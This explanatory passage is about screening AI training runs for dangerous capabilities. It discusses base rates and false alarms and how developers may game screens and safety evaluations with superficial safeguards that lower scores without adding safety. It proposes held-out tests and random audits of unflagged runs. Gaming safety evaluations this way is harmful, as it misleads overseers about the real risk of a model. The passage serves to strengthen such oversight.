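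How often dangerous runs occur is even less certain, because it is not yet known whether benign data produces unsafe capabilities in practice. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question and cite evidence that language models can be surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from separate pieces of information in their training data. But no theory predicts which capabilities will emerge in the most advanced models. Casper and colleagues call for experiments on the amount and quality of benign data needed to produce unsafe capabilities, and on how the answer changes with scale.

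How much a flag tells you depends heavily on how common dangerous runs are. If only 4 runs in 2,000 were dangerous, the same screen would catch 3 of them but raise about 200 false alarms, so only 1.5 percent of flagged runs would be dangerous. If 40 runs in 200 were dangerous, about two thirds of flagged runs would be dangerous, but the screen would miss 10 of the 40.

Screening may be most valuable where full testing is impossible. There are thousands of open-weight models, many of them modified versions of one another. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning each one to see what it can do would take too much computation.

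### When developers train to satisfy the score

A screen may stop working once passing it becomes a goal. Suppose engineers revise each flagged run until it passes, and the revisions change the score without making the run safer. If a dangerous run has a 25 percent chance of passing after each revision, independently of earlier attempts, it has a 58 percent chance of passing within three revisions. The engineers may sincerely believe they have fixed the problem, since the score is the only evidence they have.

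Safeguards have the same problem. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests of how well models withstand modification, developers have an incentive to game their evaluations with superficial safeguards. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments on medical knowledge, a developer who chose the safeguard with the lowest score would have picked unlearning over suppression, although suppression made recovery far slower.

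A company can reduce the problem by fixing the screen and its cut-off in advance, and by keeping a different test that its engineers never see, which outside evaluators could hold. The company should also fully test some unflagged runs chosen at random, because otherwise it couldn't tell if the screen had stopped working. A small sample will usually miss a rare dangerous run. If one of 177 unflagged runs is dangerous, testing 20 of them has an 11 percent chance of finding it.
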